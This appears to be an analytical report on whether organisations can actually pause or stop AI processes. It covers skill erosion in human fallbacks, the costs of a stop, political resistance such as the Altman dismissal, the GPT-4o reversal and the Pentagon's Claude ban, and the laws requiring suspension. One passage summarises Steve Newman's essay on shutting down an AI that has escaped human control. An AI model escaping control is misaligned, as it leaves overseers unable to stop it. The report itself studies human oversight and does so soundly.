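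The rate *m* is usually estimated from what people could do when they last did the work. The best-known evidence that what people can do can change comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) examined four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight possible growths. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

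Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

The study was observational, however. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the fall. The largest drops occurred at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect, but the researchers called for randomised trials.

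A later study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and 30.0% after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the loss may fade once the AI has gone. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed few examinations after the AI was removed, and the study could have missed a small change.

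Both results may be right, but they would only partly reassure an insurer, because its fallback has to work in the first days of a stop, before any recovery. The doctors in both studies also kept performing colonoscopies themselves throughout, while the insurer's reassigned staff no longer assess claims at all, so studies of complete disuse are a closer match. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, people who had learned to stitch under a microscope kept an estimated 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review, found no fixed time at which surgical skills fade. The shortest interval it reports is 11 weeks, for difficult keyhole techniques that medical students had learned. Claims assessment is a different kind of skill, so none of these figures apply to it directly.

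*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines office work at a Finnish IT services firm of almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade the firm had used ordinary accounting software, without AI, to calculate depreciation on equipment and fill in the tax forms. In 2015 it replaced the program with a general system that lacked this function. The accountants could not say which features they would need, because they did not know everything the old program had done. Much later they found that the balance sheet did not add up, because the old program had been allocating certain depreciation differences automatically and nobody had done so since the change.

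They recovered by copying the old program's forms into spreadsheets, taking courses and buying advice from the company that had sold them the program. Only three of the people interviewed had direct experience of the change, so the case cannot show how common such losses are. It does suggest that claims per day is not a sufficient measure of a fallback. The insurer's staff could decide 1,000 claims a day and still omit a fraud check they never knew the agent performed. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later study of accounting, concluded that both workers and managers can fail to notice skill erosion.

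Short experiments suggest that the way people use AI affects how well they work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading test with 168 participants. Those who had used AI solved 76% of the final problems once the researchers removed it, compared with 89% for those who had never had it. *Borrowed or kept?* reports that people told to adopt AI output reasoned worse without it 20 minutes later than people who had not used AI. Those who first had to commit to their own position did no worse than the people who had not used AI. Both experiments measured effects within a single session, so they provide little evidence about years of use. Still, an insurer could easily ask its assessors to write down an amount before seeing the agent's suggestion.

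### What a stop costs

A stop has four main costs. The organisation loses the profit it would have earned on business it cannot do during the stop. It pays for extra labour, such as overtime and temporary staff. It may owe penalties or compensation for late work. It also pays to restart, which includes testing the repaired system and clearing the backlog. The board can weigh these costs against the harm that the stop avoids.

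The European Commission's list of costs for DORA is longer and includes legal advice, communication with customers and the recovery of "lost or impaired skills". It excludes the routine cost of keeping skills up to date, because a firm would pay that even without an incident.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a US insurer with the same volumes has an agent that is overpaying some customers. Engineers need three days to find and fix the fault. Each day of the pause costs $35,000, made up of $18,000 for extra labour, $10,000 in penalties for late payment and $7,000 in lost margin. Restarting costs $60,000. If the agent kept running, it would make $40,000 a day in wrong payments that the insurer could not recover.

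| Item | Three-day pause |
|---|---|
| Daily costs, 3 × $35,000 | $105,000 |
| Restart | $60,000 |
| Total cost | $165,000 |
| Wrong payments avoided, 3 × $40,000 | −$120,000 |
| Net cost | $45,000 |

On these figures alone, the insurer would lose $45,000 less by letting the faulty agent run until the repair was ready than by pausing it. But if its board has set $1 million as the most that a stop may cost, the pause is well within that limit, and the process is governable by the financial threshold.

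The board decides in advance how large a loss the company can afford from a stop, while managers decide on the day whether stopping is worthwhile, given what they know about the fault. A stop can be worthwhile even when it exceeds the board's limit. If an agent were losing $5 million a day and a stop cost $2 million, stopping would be worthwhile, but the process would still fail a test that limited the cost of a stop to $1 million.

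For the affordability test, the total cost of $165,000 is a better figure than the net cost of $45,000, because if the alarm is false, the pause avoids no wrong payments and the insurer bears the full cost. A manager who knows the company can absorb $165,000 can order a pause before being certain of the fault.

Whether the pause is worthwhile depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If the agent's errors actually cost $55,000 a day, the pause breaks even, and on the first morning nobody can tell $40,000 from $55,000 with much confidence. The calculation also counts only the insurer's own money. An agent that wrongly refuses claims saves the company money while harming customers, so a pause would look like a pure loss. Managers also need to put a value on customers' losses, including those the company would never have to pay.

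The insurer could also limit the agent instead of pausing it completely, and a limit will often be the most economical response to a modest fault. Suppose that capping the agent's payments would cost $12,000 a day and $10,000 to lift, and would prevent $30,000 of wrong payments a day. Over three days, the cap would leave the insurer $44,000 better off.

The insurer would reach its operational limit before its financial one. At $35,000 a day, it could pause for almost 27 days before the total reached $1 million, but it would reach the five-day waiting limit in under a week. The daily cost would not stay constant for that long, however, because compensation often depends on how many claims are late and by how many days. Over a three-day pause and the 4.5 days of catching up, the waiting adds up to 33,750 claim-days. A six-day pause produces 135,000, four times as many, because the queue is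 twice as large and lasts twice as long. Managers who multiply one day's cost by the length of the pause will therefore underestimate the cost of long pauses.

### Zillow's exit from buying homes

The US property website Zillow shows how expensive it can be to abandon a business built around an algorithm. From 2018 it bought homes directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them, using software to help forecast prices. On 18 October 2021 it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later it announced it would close the business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected.

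Zillow could stop making offers in a day, but it could not undo the ones its customers had accepted. At the end of September it owned about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy about 8,200 more. It wrote down its homes by $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more than it expected to recover, and it forecast further losses of at least $240 million on homes it would buy in the fourth. It also planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce, and it was still selling the remaining homes in 2022.

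Much of this was the cost of having run the business rather than of stopping it. Zillow had already overpaid for the homes, and keeping the business open would not have recovered that money. The true exit costs were severance pay, winding-up expenses and any discount for selling quickly. A board that counts past losses as a cost of stopping will make stopping look worse than it is.

Nobody can know what Zillow would have lost if it had continued. Its rival Opendoor stayed in the market and reported a net loss of about $1.4 billion for 2022, after mortgage rates rose and house prices weakened in many places. The comparison is rough, since Opendoor was a larger buyer with different methods, but it makes it plausible that Zillow's exit was worth the cost. Zillow was also able to leave because its website remained a business in its own right and homeowners could sell to someone else. An insurer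 could not close its claims department in the same way, because it has already promised to pay claims.

A limit on purchases would have made Zillow's exit cheaper. The company could not quickly get out of the homes it owned or had agreed to buy, and their number grew with every accepted offer. A board can also limit commitments that are hard to reverse, for example by capping the value of contracts an AI process may have open at one time.

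### Whether keeping a fallback cancels the savings

The obvious objection is that companies adopt AI to spend less on labour. If the insurer has to keep enough trained assessors to replace its agent, it pays for both the people and the software, and might as well not have bought the agent.

Recent economic work gives this objection some support. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a model in which workers gain skill by dealing with the AI's failures and lose it when they leave the work to the AI. The smallest share of work they must stay actively engaged in, if their skill is not to decline, is

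γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the share of cases in which the AI fails, φ is how much a worker learns from a failure and γ is how quickly skill erodes. A more reliable AI fails less often and so provides fewer lessons. If φ and γ are equal and the AI fails in 20% of cases, workers must stay engaged in 83% of the work. If it fails in 5%, the share rises to 95%. For radiology, the paper concludes that doctors would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the machine. That would leave very little of the saving.

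Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model how much practice a cost-minimising organisation would choose to pay for. In their simulation, people and an automated checker look for errors together. With the weakest checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the best checker, it detects 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because practice no longer seemed worth paying for. This happens even though the managers in the model plan ahead and weigh the whole cost of undetected errors. If they bear only part of that cost, they maintain even less skill.

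These conclusions come from models and depend on assumptions about learning. The figure of nine in ten assumes that workers learn only from the AI's failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers workers who learn by checking correct output, and the required share still rises with reliability unless such checking teaches as much as a failure does. But organisations can train people in other ways, such as simulations or old cases with planted errors. Existing rules for safety-critical jobs require far less than nine-tenths of normal work. Gan and Gan cite US rules that require an airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and a nuclear reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour shifts a quarter. Regulators of dangerous work have therefore accepted partial practice, though such minimums do not prove that the skill survives.

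In Gan and Gan's simulation, a minimum standard also costs less than the objection suggests. If the organisation with the best checker must be able to find at least half of all errors without that checker, its costs rise by about 15%. Its total is still about a third below that of an organisation with the intermediate checker, which meets the standard at no extra cost, so most of the benefit of better AI remains.

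The insurer's own cost depends on how much fallback capacity it wants. If an assessor decides 20 claims a day, replacing the agent completely would take 200 assessors, and paying them to stand by would cancel the savings. The present fallback needs 50 assessors, who have other jobs, so the insurer pays mainly for their practice. If each spends one day a month on claims, the total is about the working time of two or three full-time employees. The insurer can test whether one day is enough by giving them claims with known errors and recording how many errors they find and how many sound claims they wrongly reject. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would distinguish a team that finds half the errors from one that finds 90%, but would not reveal a small decline since the last test.

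An organisation that saves money by cutting practice can't spend it on practice later, when the agent has already stopped. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the required level until then, the organisation has to start with 37% more skill than it needs. It would need a smaller margin if people practised during the stop or had trained help from outside.

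Spending to keep workers engaged may also benefit a firm before anything goes wrong. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), another economic model, finds that a firm that values workers' skill only as insurance against failure has less reason to keep them engaged as its AI becomes more reliable. But when workers can change employers, a job that builds skill is more attractive to them, and the firm gains from offering it.

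The better reply to the objection is that few processes need a full fallback. Shelby sorts AI processes by how critical they are and by whether the firm could replace the AI with another model, simpler software or people. A low-importance process with an easy substitute needs only ordinary monitoring. For a critical process with a substitute, the firm should set a tolerance and rehearse the switch regularly. A critical process without a substitute needs the board's explicit attention, a plan for leaving the supplier and work to create an alternative. Shelby does not count a fallback that is "documented but not resourced". The scheme is qualitative, and Shelby leaves measuring substitutability to future work.

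The backlog formula provides part of that measurement for the insurer. Its claims process is critical and has a workable substitute for only about six days, so for any longer pause it counts as a process with no substitute. The board could pay for more assessors or look for a cheaper substitute. If a simple program with fixed rules could settle 2,000 small claims a day, the fallback would handle 3,000 a day in total and the permissible pause would increase to 20 days. The program must not depend on the same policy data as the agent, or one fault could disable both.

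*When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes that, before automating a role, a company score what it would lose by giving the role to AI, including resilience and the cost of reversal. In its example, a British loan-approval role with no manual fallback scores 0.61 for lost resilience, below the limit of 0.70. The role stays partly human because its regulatory exposure, which includes a reversal cost of €200,000, scores 0.85. The example also shows a weakness of weighted scores, since a role with no manual fallback passed the item meant to detect fragility. The role would have been less likely to pass a simple limit on how long applicants can wait. With no fallback, some applicants would wait for as long as the system was off, so a bank with a 24-hour limit could not keep it off for a second day.

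## What counts as political disruption, and who might prevent a stop?

Suppose the insurer pauses its claims agent on a Monday because the agent is overpaying customers. On Wednesday the brokers who sell its policies complain to the head of sales about delays. The head of sales complains to the chief executive, and by that afternoon the agent is running again with the fault still in it. The insurer has stayed within its operational and financial thresholds, because no claimant has waited five days and the pause has cost little, but it could not keep the agent switched off.

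### A working definition

Political disruption is resistance or loss of support, inside or outside the organisation, strong enough to delay, block or undo a decision to stop. This working definition does not come from a standard. "Political" here refers to people using influence to change a decision, so it covers a dispute between two executives as well as an order from a government.

Risk managers already use several categories close to political disruption. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, treats reputational risk as the danger that customers, investors or regulators will think poorly of a bank, damaging its business relationships or access to funding. The insurer could keep the agent off despite two weeks of hostile headlines, but the brokers' complaint ended the pause without any publicity. Regulatory risk usually means penalties or losses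 from breaking rules or from rule changes. It is often a reason to stop an agent, because a regulator may punish an insurer that leaves a faulty one running.

Research on stakeholders, the groups that can affect an organisation or be affected by it, comes closer. Mitchell, Agle and Wood proposed in 1997 that managers pay most attention to groups that have power and a legitimate, urgent claim. This helps a board decide whom to consider, but it does not set a level of opposition at which a test fails. The EU's DORA thresholds cover reputational harm, but an incident can cross them without changing anyone's decision.

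Resistance can meet this definition whether or not it is justified. For example, a family waiting for emergency housing may be right to demand that the insurer restart its AI agent.

### Who could prevent a stop

The map below is a synthesis, drawn up with the insurer in mind.

| Party | Power over a stop | What a board can observe in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Withhold the order, or reverse it | Bonuses and targets that a pause would hurt |
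| Staff | Refuse fallback work, keep using the AI, resign | Which teams use the AI most, and who attends practice days |
| Unions | Contest reassignment and overtime | Whether an agreement covers emergency changes of duties |
| Customers | Complain, claim compensation, leave | Share of income from the largest, and their contract terms |
| Investors | Sell shares, vote against directors | Savings from AI that the company has promised publicly |
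| Suppliers | Charge during a pause, withhold help, lobby | Contract terms on suspension and exit |
| Regulators | Order a stop, a restart or compensation | Their response to the written plan for a stop |
| Governments | Ban a supplier, or require a service to continue | Public contracts, pending laws and open disputes |

Executives usually have the most direct power to prevent a stop, and a board can calculate how much a stop would cost them. Suppose the insurer's operations director earns a bonus if the company decides 98% of the year's claims within two days. The company receives about 1.46 million claims a year, so 29,200 can take longer without affecting the bonus. If reassigned staff start at once and take claims in order, a three-day pause makes about 3,300 claims late and the director keeps the bonus. A six-day pause makes about 33,000 late, so the director loses it, even though no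 claimant waits more than 4.5 days, which is within the board's limit. The board can remove this conflict by leaving authorised pauses out of the bonus calculation.

A union might oppose a stop, which directors may not expect because unions often resist automation. The insurer's fallback moves 50 people out of their usual jobs, perhaps with compulsory overtime, and a union could object to that. Customers whom the agent wrongly refused might have been asking for a pause, but those it overpaid have no reason to support one. Individual claimants have little influence compared with a broker that brings in a tenth of the insurer's business.

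Investors matter most when the company has told them how much the agent will save, because a long stop then contradicts a public forecast. Governments can act regardless of how well the process works. For example, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and later lifted the restrictions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

### Thresholds that a board can check

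The board can then choose events that would count as failure. The levels here are illustrative.

| Event | Insurer's threshold |
|---|---|
| Delay | Objections hold up an authorised order for more than an hour |
| Restart | Someone restarts the agent within 30 days, before engineers have shown that the fault is gone |
| Continued use | A day after the order, more than 1% of new claims still go through the agent |
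| Staff | More than five of the 50 fallback assessors refuse the work |
| Customers | Any of the five largest brokers gives notice to leave |
| Regulator | The regulator orders the insurer to end or change the stop |
| Investors | Shareholders call a meeting to remove directors over the stop |

A delay, an early restart or continued use shows that the decision to stop the agent has already failed. Losing a broker is not enough to show this, so the board has to judge how large a loss of support would make managers give in. The thirty-day period matches the time the insurer needs to correct the agent's mistakes, when pressure to restart is likely to be strongest.

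To apply these thresholds, someone has to record when an authorised person gave the order, who objected, who changed it and why. The reason matters because a restart is a success if engineers have repaired the agent, but a failure if it follows a phone call from a broker. Internal auditors could keep this record, since their pay doesn't depend on the volume of claims.

### Newman's argument about the off switch

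Software entrepreneur Steve Newman argues in his late 2023 Second Thoughts essay, *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, that people might well leave a dangerous AI running even if its off switch worked. He writes about an AI that has escaped human control, but most of his reasoning concerns the people around it.

Newman argues that a shutdown immediately harms particular people, such as shareholders, employees and customers, while everyone shares the benefit of protection from an uncertain disaster. If the shutdown works, nobody sees the disaster, so critics can say it was unnecessary. Newman's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in unusually cold weather in 1986 despite engineers' warnings. If NASA had postponed the launch, there would have been no explosion to show that the engineers were right.

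A full shutdown is so drastic that people can always argue for waiting for one more analysis. Each delay seems reasonable, but together they postpone the decision until a crisis, when someone has to make it in a hurry. Similarly, in 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have disrupted the schedule. By the time the forecast was definite, it was too late to move the rocket. Newman adds that a shutdown may be complicated to carry out, since several companies can run copies of the same model.

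His examples are mostly of leaders who waited too long, and he does not compare them with the many launches that NASA has postponed. But in one of his own cases, the company acted quickly. Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after release, because Twitter users had taught it to post offensive messages. The harm was easy to see, and no business depended on Tay. So the argument is strongest for an AI process that many people rely on and whose faults are hard to see, like the insurer's.

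Newman proposes giving the authority to an independent body, probably in government. He compares it to the range safety officer who can destroy a rocket that has gone off course. He also wants clear criteria for a shutdown, rehearsals, and a rule against using advanced AI for critical systems. An insurer that has already handed its claims to an agent cannot follow that last rule. It could still give its chief risk officer the power to pause the agent, put the triggers for a pause in writing, and ensure that the officer's bonus does not depend on claims. But Newman's main example shows that formal independence may not be enough.

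### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had clear legal authority to dismiss him and gave few details of its reasons. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Senior staff also stood to receive large sums from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

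Newman treats Altman's dismissal as a case of pressing the off switch and then having to release it. By his account, three directors wanted Altman out but needed a fourth vote. Once they had it, they feared losing it, so they acted quickly and in secret, without preparing an explanation or winning over key people.

The comparison holds for the board's position. The board had formal authority, but employees could make its decision unworkable by leaving, and an investor could do so by helping them leave. Directors could have identified most of this beforehand, including the share sale and Microsoft's interest. A corporate board that orders a stop to an AI process may similarly depend on the engineers who run it and the executives who answer to customers.

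The comparison is weaker in other respects. Altman could negotiate, call on personal loyalty and take colleagues with him to a new employer, none of which a claims agent can do. A board can limit an agent or pause it for a day, whereas a dismissal is hard to make partial or temporary. No AI system had malfunctioned, and ChatGPT kept running throughout. The journalist Ezra Klein, whom Newman quotes, concluded from interviews with both sides that the dispute was about control, not safety.

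One reader replied to Newman that he had the lesson backwards, arguing that people gave the board the benefit of the doubt at first and turned against it only when no good reason emerged. By that account, a shutdown with a real reason would have held. If money and loyalty brought Altman back, a better explanation would have changed little, but if the board's silence did, evidence of wrongdoing might have saved the decision. One case isn't enough to show which explanation is right. Either way, the insurer's board can have managers draft the explanation for a stop in advance, with the data that would support it.

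### The return of GPT-4o

Customer pressure can also reverse a stop. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built working routines around GPT-4o, while others treated it as a companion and found its successor cold. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get it back, and within a week they could choose it again. He later said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on, and promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal of GPT-4o.

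OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. It announced the retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February despite renewed protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the attachment, since free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o for months, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still a very large number of people.

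The first withdrawal failed within a day by the insurer's thresholds. But OpenAI had made a commercial decision to simplify a product and could easily run both models, so it lost little by giving in. The episode doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if GPT-4o had been dangerous. By the second attempt, users had had six months to move, the newer models offered more choice of tone, and OpenAI had given two weeks' notice. A company that has to stop a faulty process in an hour has no time for such preparation, but it can find out earlier how attached its customers are by offering them the alternative and counting how many go back.

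### The order to remove Claude from the US government

The largest case so far is the US government's attempt to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Department of Defense wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Before the break, an official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said any cut-off would need "an orderly replacement". On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

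Civilian agencies moved quickly. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, removed Anthropic from its AI testing platform and its list of approved suppliers on the same day, according to its own statement. The health department shut off Claude for its staff, and one Food and Drug Administration employee said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. About 100 Treasury engineers switched easily to other coding tools, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The State Department had built its internal chatbot on several models, so it could remove Claude and keep the chatbot.

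Opposition came from outside these agencies. FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation* lists Microsoft, employees of Google and OpenAI, and a federal workers' union among those who filed court briefs supporting Anthropic. On 26 March, 27 days after the order, Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban, and the GSA restored Anthropic's models soon afterwards. TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access* reports that health department staff also got back their earlier conversations, because the department had preserved them when it cut off access.

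The military took longer. Claude was the first AI model approved to run on its classified networks, and Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence data, relied on it. The US and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the military kept using Claude in the war. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff who were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated work with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting that the dispute would be settled before the deadline. Some people complied and went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

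The deadline also moved. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, but a memo in March moved the date to 2 September and a nearly identical one in April moved it to 29 September. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, only on 21 May. Contractors had trouble even listing where they used Claude, because other companies' software could contain it.

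Accounts of the final months conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying in September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven. On 5 October, 220 days after the announcement, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude.

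It is hard to say how much of this delay was political. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official interviewed by the BBC, attributed it to how deeply Claude had been built into Maven. The head of one contractor told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. These operational obstacles would have slowed even a workforce that fully supported the order. The agency that went slowly in the hope of a settlement is a clearer case of resistance. Resistance and operational obstacles also reinforced each other, since staff who preferred Claude had a genuine technical reason to wait.

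The order was contested, and not only by Anthropic's supporters. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that the Trump administration did not entirely agree about the company. In August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

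The government stopped using Claude because of a dispute over contract terms, so the case is weak evidence of how people would react to an AI system that was visibly failing. It does show that whether a stop lasts depends partly on who wants it and why. The civilian ban would have failed a 30-day threshold for reversal, but courts are supposed to overturn unlawful orders. A company can guard against a similar reversal by having lawyers check in advance that its contracts and the law allow the stop it is planning.

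Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The cases of the Treasury and the State Department partly support his view, although a coding tool is far easier to replace than software central to a war.

### Whether political disruption is too vague to test

Political disruption is hard to measure. The thresholds avoid part of this problem by counting events, such as a restart or a broker's notice, instead of rating how angry people are. But they apply only once a stop has begun, and a board wants to know beforehand how people will react. A short test at a quiet time will not provoke the brokers as a week-long stop would, and executives who promise in a meeting to support a pause may change their minds when it threatens their targets. OpenAI misjudged how users would react to losing GPT-4o, even though it had hundreds of millions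 of them.

The board can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance how some parties will react. If the five largest brokers agree in their contracts that the insurer may suspend automated claims for up to six days, managers no longer have to guess what those brokers would do in that time. The board also learns something useful if a broker refuses to sign. Written agreements with the union and the model's supplier work in the same way. Managers would still have to guess how the press, politicians and individual customers would react, so the board should have less confidence in a pass on this threshold than in a pass on waiting times.

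The Pentagon case also suggests a way to tell whether people are unable or unwilling to stop. The insurer can require a team that asks for more time to name what it is waiting for, such as a working login or a certified replacement. If the team still delays after receiving it, the obstacle was probably not technical.

A more serious danger is that executives will use the threshold for political disruption as an excuse to keep a faulty agent running. The head of sales, for example, could say that a pause would cross it. This misreads the threshold, which, like the limit on cost, is for testing the process in advance. If the brokers would force a restart, the process fails the test, and the board has to reduce the company's dependence on the agent or on those brokers.

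On the day of a stop, managers can reasonably use the same forecast to decide how to stop, such as whom to telephone first or whether a cap on payments would provoke less opposition than a full pause. They should not use it to justify ignoring a trigger while the agent is harming customers. There may be rare exceptions, for instance if losing its brokers would ruin the insurer and leave every claimant unpaid. The Pentagon's rules for keeping Claude past the deadline offer a model for such exceptions. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that exemptions are limited to critical work with no viable alternative and require a plan to reduce the risk. CBS News adds that a single official could grant them. An insurer could give that power to the chair of the board's risk committee and make each exemption expire after a few days,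 so the head of sales would have to ask again.

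## What do laws and supervisors require of boards?

Several bodies of law affect whether the insurer's directors must test whether they can stop an AI process. Rules on AI require some organisations to be able to stop an AI system. Financial regulation requires banks and insurers to keep important services running when technology fails, and company law requires directors to oversee the business and its risks. A company can comply fully with one of these and still be unprepared for another.

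### Duties to be able to stop an AI system

The EU's AI Act imposes detailed duties of this kind, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the developer to provide a "stop" button or its equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use.

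If a bank discovered that its AI model gave unfairly low credit scores to applicants from one ethnic group, Article 26 would require it to suspend the model, even if it no longer employed enough loan officers to take over. Financial firms can meet the Act's duty to monitor their systems by following their existing governance rules, but as worded, that concession does not cover the duty to suspend.

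These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the duties would probably not apply to the insurer's agent, because the Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention claims on cars and houses.

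In the US, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) similarly recommends that organisations set up mechanisms, and assign people, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. Neither Article 26 nor the NIST provision calls for the board itself to approve, review or test anything.

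### Duties to keep the service running

Financial regulators are much more specific about what boards must do. In the UK, the board of a bank or insurer must approve the firm's impact tolerances and a written self-assessment of how well it complies with the rules. The EU's DORA and Australia's CPS 230 have comparable requirements. CPS 230, which has applied since July 2025, is a standard from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds.

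| Rules | The board approves | The board reviews | The firm tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | Important services, impact tolerances, self-assessment | All three, regularly | Whether it stays within tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios |
| DORA (EU) | Technology continuity policy, recovery plans, policy on technology suppliers | All three, periodically | Continuity plans at least once a year, and exit plans for suppliers of critical services |
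| CPS 230 (Australia) | Continuity plan, tolerance levels, policy on suppliers | Test results, and reports on important suppliers | Its continuity plan for all critical operations, with an exercise every year |

These rules were not written for AI, but they apply whether people or software perform a service. CPS 230 names claims processing as a critical operation for insurers, unless an insurer can justify leaving it out. For each critical operation, the board approves the longest disruption it will tolerate, the most data the firm may lose, and the minimum level of service while alternative arrangements are in use. A fallback must meet that minimum to pass a test. If the insurer's board sets it at 1,000 claims a day and the reassigned staff process only 600, the insurer fails the test.

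DORA requires a financial firm that buys technology for a critical or important function to have an exit strategy, so that it can leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming the service its clients receive. The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house. The contract must also provide a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

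An exit plan of this sort helps little with a sudden stop. The insurer might have an excellent plan for moving its agent to another company's model over six months with the current supplier's cooperation, but if the model became unavailable this afternoon, its fallback would still last only six days. A board that receives a report on "tested exit arrangements" should therefore ask how much notice the testers assumed.

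A duty to stop using a system can also conflict with a duty to keep a service running. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the bank with the discriminatory credit model to suspend it, while DORA will still require the bank to keep its critical functions running. If lending is one of those functions and the bank has no other way of assessing applicants, it may be unable to comply with both laws.

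### What APRA found when it looked at AI

On 30 April, APRA (2026) sent a letter about AI to every firm it supervises. In late 2025 it had examined selected large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, which run pension funds. All were adopting AI, and many were trying or introducing it in areas such as claims triage, loan processing and customer service.

Few of these firms had shown robust contingency planning or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI supplier. Some depended heavily on one supplier for several uses. Their contracts often lagged behind practice, and APRA saw little evidence of terms covering model changes or incident notification. AI can also arrive inside other software, where the firm may not be able to see which model it relies on and so cannot plan for losing it.

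APRA also found weak controls over decommissioning, the permanent removal of an AI system from use. Where AI supports critical operations, APRA expects firms to have "credible fallback processes", and they should consider whether replacing a critical supplier is feasible in plausible failure scenarios, including failures that affect the whole system. The letter does not report how many firms met the expectation on fallback.

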